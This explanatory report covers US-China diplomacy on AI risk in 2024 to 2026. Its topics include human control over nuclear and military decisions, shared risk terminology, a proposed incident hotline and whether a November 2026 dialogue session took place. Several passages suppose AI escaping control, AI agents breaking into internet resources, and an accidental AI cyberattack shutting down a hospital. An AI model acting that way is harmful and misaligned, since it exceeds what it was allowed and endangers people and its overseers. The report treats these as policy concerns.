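Rivals can also look for measures that require so little sacrifice that even a doubter gains from them. In the earlier example, a state would give up 2 units to halve the risk only if it put the chance of disaster above 4 percent. A measure that removes a twentieth of the risk in exchange for 0.04 units is worthwhile to any state that puts the chance above 0.8 percent, so a government that estimates 1 percent would accept it. The drawback is that 95 percent of the risk remains.

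In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state that leaves that decision to a machine endangers itself as well as its rival, so a leader could agree without believing that AI might escape control. Agreement was also easy partly because it changed little. The United States had already adopted the same policy for its own forces, and the statement did not provide for inspection or stop either country from using AI in warning systems or to advise commanders.

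After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced an understanding that a human should be involved before any major military operation. It covers more but is less certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems.

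Centrum.cz also raises the question of what would count as human involvement, since a commander might approve a whole operation or have to confirm each strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine-chosen target would satisfy Bessent's wording but exercise little control.

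A Chinese proposal also focuses on definitions and calls for common terms to describe AI risks. This would require even less agreement about the danger, because two governments can define "loss of control" in the same way and still disagree about how likely it is. Common terms would at least stop them from discussing both chips and runaway systems as "AI safety". There is a modest precedent in the glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers, led by China, published in 2015. All five have continued to modernise their arsenals since then.

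Washington and Beijing have not settled on a name for the technology. After the September 2026 summit, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry still called it AI in its account, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on at that summit has a better precedent. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. On 8 June 1967, two weeks before Glassboro, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. The two governments disagreed about almost everything else in the Middle East that week, but neither wanted to start a war by accident.

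An incident in February 2023 supports the American worry that Beijing would stop talking in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

An AI incident would also be harder to explain than a flight of aircraft. The Straits Times reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how either government could assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. An attacker would also claim it was an accident, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A government could support it by handing over the addresses the agents were working from and instructions for blocking them. An attacker would be reluctant to do that because it would lose its access. The channel would be most useful if it carried such information as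 well as assurances.

The two governments have yet to explain what the channel is for. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Experts gave VOA different answers. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the July attack on Hugging Face had struck a Chinese company, it would have met Triolo's test but might not have met Chan's.

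Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn a rival about incidents it hasn't heard of. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A company that has just lost control of its agents may have to describe what those agents can do, and its government will hesitate to share that description with a rival.

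Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI gave him more leeway to approve talks with China. If Chan is right, the talks could become harder to sustain as Chinese models catch up. Chan also thought anything like an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Whether the AI dialogue met in November 2026

China's Commerce Ministry has confirmed one session of the dialogue, the September talks that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led in New York, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. After the summit later that month, both governments announced that the next exchange would take place by or in November. Wallstreetcn also reported that when a reporter asked on 8 October for a date, the Chinese foreign ministry referred the question to "the competent authorities".

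Some reports in November made the dialogue sound further along than it was. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) was based on a speech Bessent gave on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met, and did not describe any session of the dialogue. According to the Chinese account quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the presidents then discussed AI in Shenzhen and promised to cooperate more on it. They announced no major breakthrough, and their summit was separate from the dialogue that He and Bessent lead.

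The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month. No official account of a session on the 27th is known, so it is unconfirmed whether the officials met or, if they did, what they agreed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
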